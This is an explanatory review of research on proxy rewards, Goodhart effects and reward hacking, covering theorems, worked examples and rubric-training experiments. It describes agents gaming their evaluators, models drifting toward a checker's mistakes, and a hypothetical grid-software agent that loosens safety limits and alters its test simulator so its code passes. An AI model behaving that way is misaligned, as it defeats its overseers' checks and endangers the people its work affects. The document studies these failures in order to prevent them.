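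The agent must protect attributes nobody has listed for it. Researchers have tried to approximate this with an impact penalty, which penalizes changes to the overall state of the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

### Changing the proxy as the world changes

The other remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the agent off. Checks alone guarantee nothing, because before the first one the agent could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one. Given that worst case, the safest choice is to switch the agent off immediately.

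Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise the proxy. They then prove that if the proxy covers the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any change that raises the proxy and stays close to the current state also raises true utility. If the agent changes the world slowly enough relative to how often the person checks, the person can keep choosing new proxies and utility will keep rising.

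At the platform's starting state, ad revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.25, compared with 0.08 for diversity and well-being. The original proxy is therefore the right one to begin with, but the designer should stop using it once all four attributes reach 5. Hadfield-Menell suggests this may partly explain why optimisation often works well in the short term. People choose objectives that suit circumstances close to the present, and those objectives fail when the world has changed enough.

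The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before the best state. For example, at (4, 4, 4, 7.21), where the total is 19.2, the first three attributes are equally sensitive, and a two-attribute proxy has to leave one of them out.

Combining the two remedies solves this problem. At each check, the person chooses a proxy made up of the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others constant. From (4, 4, 4, 7.21), this produces the following steps:

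1. The agent balances one of the 4s against the 7.21, giving (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83) and a total of 19.7.
2. It balances a 5.83 against a 4, giving (5, 5, 4, 5.83) and a total of 19.8.
3. It balances the remaining 4 and 5.83, giving (5, 5, 5, 5) and a total of 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state if utility is concave and the constraint is convex, which roughly means that each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources than the last. The result also requires an agent that can leave the omitted attributes unchanged and will let people change its proxy.

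Neth objects that the procedure requires the designer to measure too much. Any attribute may need to enter the proxy at some point, and working out its sensitivity requires knowing how it affects true utility. Designers use proxies because they lack this information. Neth prefers a more modest approach in which the designer only needs to notice whether things are getting better or worse, stops the agent when they get worse, and looks for a better proxy.

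This version can miss the best state, and utility may fall from the start. A decline can also be hard to notice, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. The platform's designer might see well-being fall for months without knowing whether the ranking system was responsible. Even so, the approach requires much less of the designer, and Hadfield-Menell's later experiments with people who revise proxies give some idea of how repeated design works in practice.

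### Testing the assumptions

Most people's preferences don't fit the assumption that more of every attribute is always better. A platform's owner may want varied content without wanting unlimited variety. But Neth points out that the first theorem doesn't need this assumption, because its proof uses only the proxy and the constraint. The theorem holds even if the proxy measures something the designer does not value at all. If a designer cares only about x and uses y as a proxy because the two usually go together, completely optimising y will still drive x to its minimum.

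However, the proxy does have to keep increasing. If the platform's proxy stopped rising at 10, the agent could stop at the best state, but (5, 5, 0, 0) would score just as well on the proxy despite being worth only 10.

More seriously, the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Suppose Neth's designer measures utility on an S-shaped scale from 0 to 1, with x + y still determining which states are better. The agent acts as before and reaches the same states, but every possible state now has a utility above 0, so the set of possible states with a utility of at least 0 is unbounded and compactness fails. The second theorem would therefore not cover a designer who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get, although the proxy would be no safer.

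Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that every possible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Together with the first theorem, this implies that complete optimisation leaves the designer worse off than doing nothing. The condition depends only on how the designer ranks states, so the choice of scale does not matter.

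If well-being on the platform fell to zero, the other three attributes could add up to at most 17.3. Actual Balance therefore holds for a platform that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), worth 18, but fails at (2, 2, 6, 6), worth 16. The two-attribute proxy does harm from there too, so the condition, though sufficient for a loss, isn't necessary. Neth considers the condition plausible because the present world is already somewhat balanced, and reducing an important attribute to its minimum would usually make things worse.

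Both theorems also concern the long run and do not establish how quickly the agent gets there, so they do not apply to an agent that stops early. On the platform, the world is in its best state when the agent reaches 71% of the highest proxy value, and by 99% the agent has undone all of its earlier benefit. Events outside the agent's control could also prevent it from driving the omitted attributes to their floors, though Neth warns against relying on this.

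The remaining assumption is that all the attributes share a budget. If diversity and well-being had a separate budget, the agent would gain nothing by lowering them. It might even protect well-being if happier users brought in more ad revenue. Whether omitting an attribute is dangerous therefore depends on what it competes with, as well as how much it matters.

### Proxies that include every attribute

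A designer who listed every attribute could still give them the wrong weights. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with everything the designer values but trade the attributes off differently. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if expected true value ends at or below η as optimisation becomes unlimited, whatever method the agent uses to optimise.

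When the range of possible attribute values is bounded, they prove that such a proxy exists if and only if some state on the Pareto front for these attributes has a true value of η or less. On the platform, the worst state on the front is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a true value of 10. Some proxy that increases with all four attributes will therefore lead to that state, whose true value is lower than the 14.1 that the two-attribute proxy achieves.

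A simple weighted sum of all the attributes can also be a worse proxy than one that leaves two out. If the proxy gives ad revenue ten times the weight of each other attribute, the agent ends with about 9.9 units of ad revenue and 1 of each of the others, for a total of 12.8. Including all the attributes does guarantee that the agent ends on the Pareto front, so it can reach the worst possible state only if that state is also on the front, which Cross and colleagues consider unnatural.

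A designer might test how often a proxy agrees with the true values. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. The designer values the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. A proxy can match the first three values but give the crash a value of 1. It agrees with the designer in three cases out of four, but an agent that maximises it will cause the crash.

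More switches make the test less useful. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and a proxy with the wrong value for just one of them can still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues prove that if the designer considers no setting perfect, only agreement on every setting rules out all catastrophic proxies. If the designer considers some settings perfect, a catastrophic proxy must usually assign wrong values to all of them and to a bad setting, so the designer can tolerate more errors. For continuous worlds, they prove that a proxy can agree very closely with the true values on nearly all states and still be catastrophic, because it can have a narrow spike at the worst state.

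These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spike is unnatural and that estimating this likelihood would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the outcome of optimising a proxy depends on the distribution of the proxy's errors. If very large errors are rarer than very high true values, a top proxy score usually reflects real quality, and strong optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm.

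Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With twenty switches, if the proxy wrongly ranks one setting that causes a crash above all the others, an agent that maximises the proxy would pick that setting every time, while a quantilizer choosing from the top 1% of settings would pick it about once in 10,000 attempts.

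### Mistaking means for ends

Designers can also make a proxy worse by adding a reward for something they want only as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) distinguish terminal goals, which people value for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help them achieve other goals. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that sees only the choice cannot tell which is true, although a healthier ice cream would be more welcome in the second case.

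Their main example has three states. The numbers below are one case that fits it:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | Stay, or try to reach the instrumental goal, with a 1% chance of success per step |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 5 | Stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 100 | Return to the common state |

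An agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of 0.97 per step and an average proxy reward of 1.03. Staying at the instrumental goal forever earns a proxy reward of 5 per step, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the instrumental goal has this effect, even though 0.99 is only a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal.

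Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for proxies that mix the true reward with each state's value, which reflects the rewards that can follow from that state. However small the share of value, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. Potential shaping avoids the problem because its bonuses cancel out.

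Methods that learn rewards from people's choices can produce this kind of mixture unintentionally. When people compare two short pieces of behaviour, they may consider where each is likely to lead as well as what it has already achieved, but standard methods assume they consider only the rewards already earned. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant, so more data would not correct the error. In the three-state example, this learned reward makes the agent stay at the instrumental goal whenever the terminal reward exceeds a threshold slightly above 1.

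The problem arises when high-reward states are hard to revisit, while the states leading to them are easy to revisit but have a low reward themselves. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward gave a high score to being at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

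Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on a reward learned from therapists' choices. Human therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then gradually increase the time. If the learned reward assigns value to each short success in itself, the AI therapist could keep repeating the easy exercise, because a cured patient would no longer need therapy and the reward would stop.

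## When the evaluator measures fewer qualities than matter

Schools that pay teachers by their pupils' test scores use a proxy that omits much of what the schools want. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which standardised tests do not capture. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model in which the critics can be right, and AI researchers have since adapted it to rewards.

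### Pay that redirects effort

In the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each task it can measure. Raising the rate for one task makes the worker do more of it, but can also draw attention away from the others. Suppose tests measure basic skills exactly and nothing measures higher-order thinking. As long as the teacher does some of both, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

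α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂.

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₂₂ is how quickly teaching thinking becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much more tiring teaching thinking becomes as the teacher spends more effort on basic skills. If the tasks do not compete, C₁₂ is 0 and the teacher should receive the full benefit of the extra work. If the teacher's hours are interchangeable and equally useful in both tasks, the best rate is zero, even though the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

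A fixed wage is useful only if people do some work without extra pay, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they do, up to a point. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder to remodel a house and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the builder gives no attention to these unmeasured qualities, the job is worthless. The best contract then has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind risk, because any bonus would shift all of the builder's attention to speed. With a fixed price, the builder is equally willing to divide their attention in any way, and can follow the owner's wishes.

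Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider remedies that leave pay alone. An employer can restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasured task, or split the work so that one person does all the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) uses a related model to show that pay based on something other than the employer's objective generally fails to produce the best behaviour, even when the worker is indifferent to risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

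### An agent that partly shares the objective

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents. They start from five axioms, which they think no alignment researcher should be able to deny:

| Axiom | What it states |
|---|---|
| Multi-dimensional quality | The agent's work has N qualities, where N is at least 2 |
| Finite evaluation | The evaluation has K dimensions, where K is less than N |
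| Effective optimisation | The agent's effort responds to the evaluation |
| Finite resources | The agent has a limited budget of effort, B |
| Combinatorial interaction | An agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities to get right, for some constant α above 0 and at most 1 |

Their results also need assumptions about how the agent behaves. Each quality rises with the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns, and the agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. If the designer gives quality i the weight wᵢ and the evaluation rewards it with weight rᵢ, the agent's effective weight is

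- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality, and
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

The gap parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with λ close to 0 almost fully shares the designer's objective, and one with λ close to 1 cares about little except the evaluation. The proofs rely mostly on this assumption, which is much easier to deny than the axioms. The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, cares only about its proxy.

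Suppose an AI assistant writes reports whose completeness, clarity and accuracy matter equally to the designer, but the evaluator can measure only completeness and clarity. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the assistant has 9 units of effort. The designer wants it to spend 3 units on each, for a total quality of 3√3, or about 5.20. With λ = 0.5 and reward weights of 1, the effective weights are 1, 1 and 0.5. Because quality is the square root of effort, the best effort for each quality is proportional to the square of its weight, so the assistant spends 4 units on completeness, 4 on clarity and 1 on accuracy. Total quality falls to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

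Other versions of the example give different results:

| Case | Completeness | Clarity | Accuracy | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's ideal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| Reward weights of 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Reward weights of 0.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 5.05 |
| Reward weights of 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 5.19 |
| Assistant cares only about the evaluation | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 |

In their first proposition, Wang and Huang generalise the shift away from accuracy. They state that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designer would want, that its allocation differs from the ideal, and that the designer is worse off as a result.

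The proof uses the ratio of each effective weight to the designer's weight, which is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. At its optimum, the agent gains equally from a little more effort on any quality, since otherwise it would move effort to where it gained more. If it spent at least the ideal amount on one unmeasured quality, equal gains would require it to spend at least the ideal amount on every other unmeasured quality and more than the ideal amount on every measured one. The total would then exceed the budget, so the agent must spend less than the ideal amount on every unmeasured quality.

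This argument requires that both the agent's allocation and the designer's ideal allocation include some effort on every quality. If completeness were so valuable that the designer wanted all the effort spent on it, the agent might spend it all there, and nothing would be lost. Wang and Huang suggest that cases with zero effort on some qualities only strengthen their conclusions, but this case contradicts two of the proposition's three parts. Square roots avoid the problem because they make the first bit of effort on any quality extremely productive.

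Even where the proposition holds, the loss need not be large. In the main example the designer loses less than 4%, and would lose 18% if the assistant cared only about the evaluation. The unlimited losses that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found require an attribute that can fall without limit, but the qualities here cannot fall below zero.

The table also shows that weaker rewards bring the assistant closer to the ideal, as in the economic model. But an employer who weakens incentives usually gets less work, while Wang and Huang's agent always uses its full budget. Their designer would therefore do best with almost no reward, so it is hard to see why anyone would build an evaluator. Presumably earlier training gave the agent part of the objective, and the model takes this as given.

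Wang and Huang also describe better measurement and a smaller gap as complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. They give an intuition for this but no proof, and in the example a smaller gap makes better measurement less valuable. Also measuring accuracy would gain the designer 0.2 when λ is 0.5, but only 0.006 when λ is 0.1, because an assistant that already shares the objective hardly needs measuring.

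### Predicting which qualities suffer

Economists seldom know exactly how a performance measure responds to each kind of work, but AI developers can often calculate this for a reward model, the trained model that scores an agent's outputs. Wang and Huang therefore propose a distortion index, Dᵢ, which divides the agent's effective weight on each quality by the designer's. They state that a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1, provided that effort is equally productive for every quality. For example, if human raters reward pleasing answers more than the designer would, the index for user satisfaction is above 1 and the theory predicts that the agent will flatter users.

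The cutoff of 1 is wrong. With reward weights of 0.8, completeness and clarity each have an index of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9, so under that cutoff they should get less than 3 units of effort, but they get about 3.9. The index for accuracy is only 0.5, so effort shifts from accuracy to the other two.

The error also occurs in the other direction. If the reward weights were 1.2 for completeness and 5 for clarity, completeness would have an index of 1.1 but get only about 1 unit of effort, because most of the budget would go to clarity. In this example, the correct cutoff is the square root of the average squared index, which is 0.79 for reward weights of 0.8. A designer therefore has to know the index of every quality to tell whether any one quality will get too much effort.

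The order of the index values is more reliable. If every quality gets some effort, the quality with the highest index gets more than its ideal share and the one with the lowest gets less. For measured qualities, this order depends only on the ratios rᵢ/wᵢ, so the designer can work it out without knowing λ.

The size of the index depends on the units of the reward, which are arbitrary. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) compared two models that developers use. The typical difference in score between a preferred and a rejected answer was roughly 4 to 10 points for one model and 0.02 to 0.10 for the other. A designer who used these numbers directly in the formula would get very different indices for models that might have the same preferences.

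Nadaf's library includes its own version of the index, which estimates how well a set of test questions covers each quality. Nadaf proposes to test it by training a reward model with one quality left out of its evaluation, calculating the index, and then training an agent to see whether that quality declines. As of April 2026, Nadaf had not run this experiment.

### What a single score can convey

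Wang and Huang argue that using a single evaluator to judge a whole piece of work makes the problem worse. By their count, a single score has K = 1, so it controls one direction in the space of qualities and leaves the agent free in all the others.

But if the assistant's single score were the sum of completeness, clarity and accuracy, it would weight all three equally, and the assistant would choose the ideal 3, 3 and 3. The designer's objective is also a weighted sum, so it too increases in only one direction. Changes at right angles to that direction don't affect its value, so the score doesn't need to control them. Separate scores for completeness and clarity would give the assistant two numbers instead of one, but would still lead to 4, 4 and 1.

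The designer is therefore limited by whether the evaluator can observe accuracy. A single score need not distort effort, but there are practical reasons to measure qualities separately. A single score hides which quality fell short, which makes a faulty agent harder to diagnose. An evaluator that reads a long report as a whole may also miss errors that a specific check would catch.

Hiding which quality the evaluator will measure can also help. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a company that trains a model to do well on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They prove that a fixed, published benchmark that omits some tasks cannot guarantee the best result for society, because the company may have no reason to work on the omitted ones. If the evaluator instead scores the model on one task drawn at random from a private collection, the company's best response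 is to train for every task it thinks the collection might contain, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. In the report-writing example, an assistant that expected to be checked on one of the three qualities, chosen at random with equal probability, would again choose 3, 3 and 3.

This can lead the company to work on tasks the evaluator has never heard of, as long as the company thinks they might appear. But a score from one random task is noisy. Using more tasks in each round reduces the noise but reveals the collection faster, and once the company knows what is in the collection, it can specialise again. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep finding new tasks.

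### Evidence from rubrics

Some recent experiments come close to testing the theory. Developers often train language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another AI model checks one by one. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions this way, with a capable model as the checker. They then asked three stronger AI models to compare its answers before and after this training, without using the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

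The pattern fits what the rubrics measured. In a sample of rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. But Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run per setting, and they describe the link between the rubric's contents and the decline as a correlation.

The mechanism also seems to differ from the one in Wang and Huang's model. Their agent neglects accuracy because it uses its fixed budget on other qualities. The trained models instead wrote much longer answers, which were less concise and contained more claims, including more false ones. Working more on one quality directly made others worse, which Wang and Huang's model does not allow for.

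A quality can decline even when the evaluator measures it. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes training in which the total rubric reward kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated and the score on the rubric's conciseness criteria fell. This is consistent with the corrected index, under which an agent puts less effort into a measured quality if effort on other qualities raises the reward more.

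The way the evaluator combines its measurements also matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics. Its score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Because the reward was a sum, the model could miss a decision such as an emergency referral and make up the points with easy advice. The paper also tests two other ways to combine the same criteria. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when the answer met all of them recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, so in this case a holistic score caused less distortion than a sum of separate checks.

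The researchers also found signs of the problem without training anything, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Wang and Huang suggest using similar edits to estimate a reward model's weights when its internal workings are unavailable. The researchers' results are encouraging for predicting distortion in advance, although they chose edits that resembled what trained models were already known to do.

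### More tools and more qualities

An agent with many tools has to use each one properly and also combine them properly, for instance by passing one tool's output to another in the right units. Wang and Huang's second proposition states that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that the evaluator can measure shrinks towards zero. Suppose a fifth of all pairs of tools interact and the evaluator can afford five checks per tool:

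| Tools | Qualities | Affordable checks | Largest share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 500 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 5,000 | 5% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the axiom that a constant share of pairs interact. If each new tool interacted with only three earlier ones, there would be at most four qualities per tool, and five checks per tool would always be enough.

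Wang and Huang then conclude that distortion must increase as coverage falls. They cite their first proposition, but it shows only that some distortion exists, and distortion can in fact shrink as coverage falls. With λ = 0.5 and reward weights of 1, an agent whose evaluator measures two of three equally valued qualities loses 3.8% of the ideal total. With one of three measured, it loses 5.7%, but with one of a hundred it loses only 0.5%. When nearly every quality is unmeasured, the agent divides most of its effort evenly among the unmeasured ones, as the designer would, and its extra effort on the single measured quality takes little from each of them.

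If the evaluator instead rewards the one measured quality as though it stood for all hundred, with a reward weight of 100, the designer loses about 80%. Whether more tools increase distortion therefore depends on how the reward weights change as coverage falls, which Wang and Huang leave open.

One testable prediction is that giving the same model more tools should make it worse on qualities nobody evaluates. Existing studies of large tool sets don't test this. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) compares agents that see every available tool with agents that see only a selection suited to the task. Agents that saw every tool had a success rate 2.9 percentage points lower, but the uncertainty range ran from 7.0 points lower to 0.5 points higher. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, scores were 9.8 points lower with 170 tools than with six, though the decline was uneven. The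 extra tools offered similar analyses based on different assumptions, and agents sometimes mixed their outputs as if they were comparable.

The fifth axiom describes this kind of interaction. But both studies report qualities that their evaluators scored. To test the prediction, researchers would have to leave some qualities out of the evaluation, vary the number of tools, and measure the omitted qualities.

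### Agents that weaken their evaluators

So far the evaluator has stayed the same whatever the agent does. Wang and Huang also consider agents that make their work harder to evaluate. They assume that as an agent becomes more capable, its work becomes more complex, while the number of qualities the evaluator can effectively measure stays the same or falls. They conjecture that above some level of capability, the agent will start spending effort on weakening the evaluation, so a more capable agent could leave the designer worse off than a less capable one.

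They give a partial argument that the returns from ordinary work diminish as capability grows, so manipulation eventually yields more, but they acknowledge that they have not proved this in general. A more basic difficulty is that the agent in their model would gain nothing from manipulation. If the evaluator stopped measuring clarity, the assistant would lose the reward for clarity, and the highest value it could reach on its own objective would fall from 4.5 to 3.7. The conjecture holds only if the evaluator gives credit for work it cannot check.

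Real evaluators do sometimes give such credit. Mahmoud and colleagues trained an agent with a weaker checker. Of the criteria that the checker newly marked as met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. The checker had not changed, but the agent's answers had moved towards its mistakes. Agents two and four times as large showed about the same increase, so this experiment gives no sign that more capable agents degrade an evaluation further. With the stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise.

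## How many bits a safe reward needs

People can correct a proxy's errors as they find them, but each correction adds only a little information about the objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a lower bound, in bits, on the information a reward would need from the start for an extremely capable agent to maximise it safely. They argue that no designer could supply that many bits. The bound depends mainly on two quantities, and they don't estimate either of them.

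### Rewards that score outcomes

The bound applies to rewards that depend only on the outcome, meaning the whole course of future observations, and not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call these rewards consequentialist. They are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. A deontological reward instead scores actions directly, as when developers train a model to imitate what people do.

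Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises the proxy reward but also makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. A designer who foresaw this could rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many other possible failures to list in advance.

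In this model, the designer writes the proxy first. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer therefore can't adapt the proxy to what turns out to be possible.

The mutual information between the proxy and the true reward measures how many bits one reveals about the other. If the agent constructs the proxy from a message of fixed length k bits sent by the designer, k must be at least as large as this mutual information, because the proxy cannot contain more information about the true reward than the message did.

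### Two baselines and a threshold

Suppose the grid agent has 1,000 policies. Of these, 901 leave the grid running as it does today, and each of the other 99 causes a different disaster. The true reward is 1 for the safe outcome and 0 for a disaster. Someone who picks a policy at random has a 90.1% chance of a safe outcome.

Now suppose the agent knows what every policy does but maximises a reward that scores the 100 possible outcomes at random. It picks the outcome with the highest score, which has only a 1% chance of being the safe one. The chance is this low even though most policies are safe, because a capable agent can aim for any of the outcomes and 99 of them are unsafe.

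The figure of 0.901 is an example of what Marklund and colleagues call the contemporary value, V₀, which is the highest expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. The figure of 0.01 is an example of the primordial value, V̄, which is the best an agent can expect if it knows the environment but optimises a reward that contains no information about what the designer wants.

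Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from competence. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might change the world beyond recognition.

The paper sets a safety threshold V† between the two baselines and calls expected performance below it catastrophic. A threshold of 0.5 would require the agent to keep the grid safe at least half the time, which is much less often than a random policy does.

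### The bound

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability of it that any policy can achieve. Since the designer does not yet know the environment, the theorem uses the average attainability over the possible environments. Let p be the highest average attainability of any outcome.

Theorem 1 makes two assumptions about the true reward. Its values for different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and it is independent of what the agent is able to attain. If the agent's expected true reward is to reach V†, the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂ must then satisfy

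I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ q),

where

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The baseline q is V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises an uninformative reward. True rewards range from −1 to 1, so large gains and losses can cancel and leave V̄ close to zero. The proof treats losses as zero, which raises the average, and the σ̄/2 term allows for this increase. If no true reward is negative, the baseline can be V̄.

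The factor D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events, one with probability V† and one with probability q. It is the number of bits needed to make something happen with probability V† when it would otherwise happen with probability q. If 1% of outcomes are safe, a random list of a million outcomes has about one chance in 2^(2.3 million) of being at least half safe. To identify such a list in an agreed catalogue of random lists, the designer would need a catalogue number about 2.3 million bits long, or 2.3 bits per outcome in the list.

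The factor 1/p is roughly the number of entries the list needs. One safe outcome is not enough, because the agent may be unable to attain it. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent has to go through a million on average to find one it can attain.

### Why the bits add up

Marklund and colleagues first prove the bound for a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Each outcome is safe with probability q and attainable with probability p, independently of the others, and each policy leads to one outcome for certain. With q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the proof runs as follows:

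1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, and let chance decide which one group is attainable. Every outcome then has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, as required.
2. The agent chooses the outcome that the proxy scores highest within the attainable group. Its chance of a safe result is therefore the average, over all the groups, of the chance that the group's top-scoring outcome is safe.
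3. With an uninformative proxy, this chance is 1% in every group. To raise it to V in one group, the proxy must contain at least D(V ‖ 0.01) bits about the true rewards in that group.
4. Information about one group reveals nothing about any other, because the true rewards are independent. The total is therefore at least the sum over all the groups.
5. D is convex, so an uneven spread of information costs at least as much as an even one. To reach V† on average, the proxy needs at least a million times D(V† ‖ 0.01) bits.

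The last step shows that the designer can't save bits by covering only some of the groups. Suppose the designer identified a safe outcome in half of the groups and ignored the rest. Each identification would take log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, for a total of 3.3 million bits. The agent would be safe 50.5% of the time. Spreading the bits evenly across all the groups needs at least 2.4 million bits to reach the same rate.

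The full proof allows policies with random outcomes and true rewards of any size. It ranks all outcomes by the proxy. No single place in the ranking can account for more than a share p of what eventually happens, so the agent's average can be high only if outcomes are good across about 1/p places, each of which requires bits.

### What the bound comes to

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits, or 0.29 megabytes. Other values give the following minimum sizes:

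| Baseline q | D, in bits | Attainability of one in a million | Attainability of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.29 megabytes | 0.29 gigabytes |
| One in a million | 9.0 | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes |

The bound grows in proportion to 1/p but only with the logarithm of 1/q. If the designer accepted a threshold of 0.1, the first entry would fall from 0.29 megabytes to 0.026. Letting the message length vary with the true reward would save only about 23 bits out of 2.33 million.

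None of these files is large by modern computing standards, and a learned reward model can easily be bigger than 21 gigabytes. But if the information has to come from people comparing options, each comparison provides at most one bit, so 0.29 megabytes would take at least 2.33 million comparisons. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than three years of full-time work. At the same rate, 0.29 gigabytes would take more than three thousand years.

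Marklund and colleagues consider much larger amounts. They suggest that describing one outcome of the coding agent, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. That would total millions or billions of terabytes, which they call prohibitive.

This calculation uses the length of an outcome's description, but the theorem depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, a designer can single out a safe one with about seven bits, however many terabytes of logs each outcome contains. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion). That is conceivable if outcomes include every possible string of characters in the logs, since nearly all such strings are gibberish. It is much less plausible if outcomes are possible futures that a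 designer would regard as different.

The claim that a safe reward needs prohibitively many bits therefore holds only if baselines or attainabilities are far below those in the table. Marklund and colleagues give reasons to expect small values but don't estimate them.

### Whether outcomes resemble one another

Counting every detail of an outcome can make attainabilities very low, but the theorem's assumption of independent rewards can then fail. Suppose the grid's logs also record thirty tosses of a fair coin. No policy can produce any exact log with a probability above 1 in 2³⁰, which is less than one in a billion. With a baseline of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives at least 0.31 gigabytes. But the assumption fails here because the designer does not care about the coin, so logs that differ only in the tosses have the same true reward.

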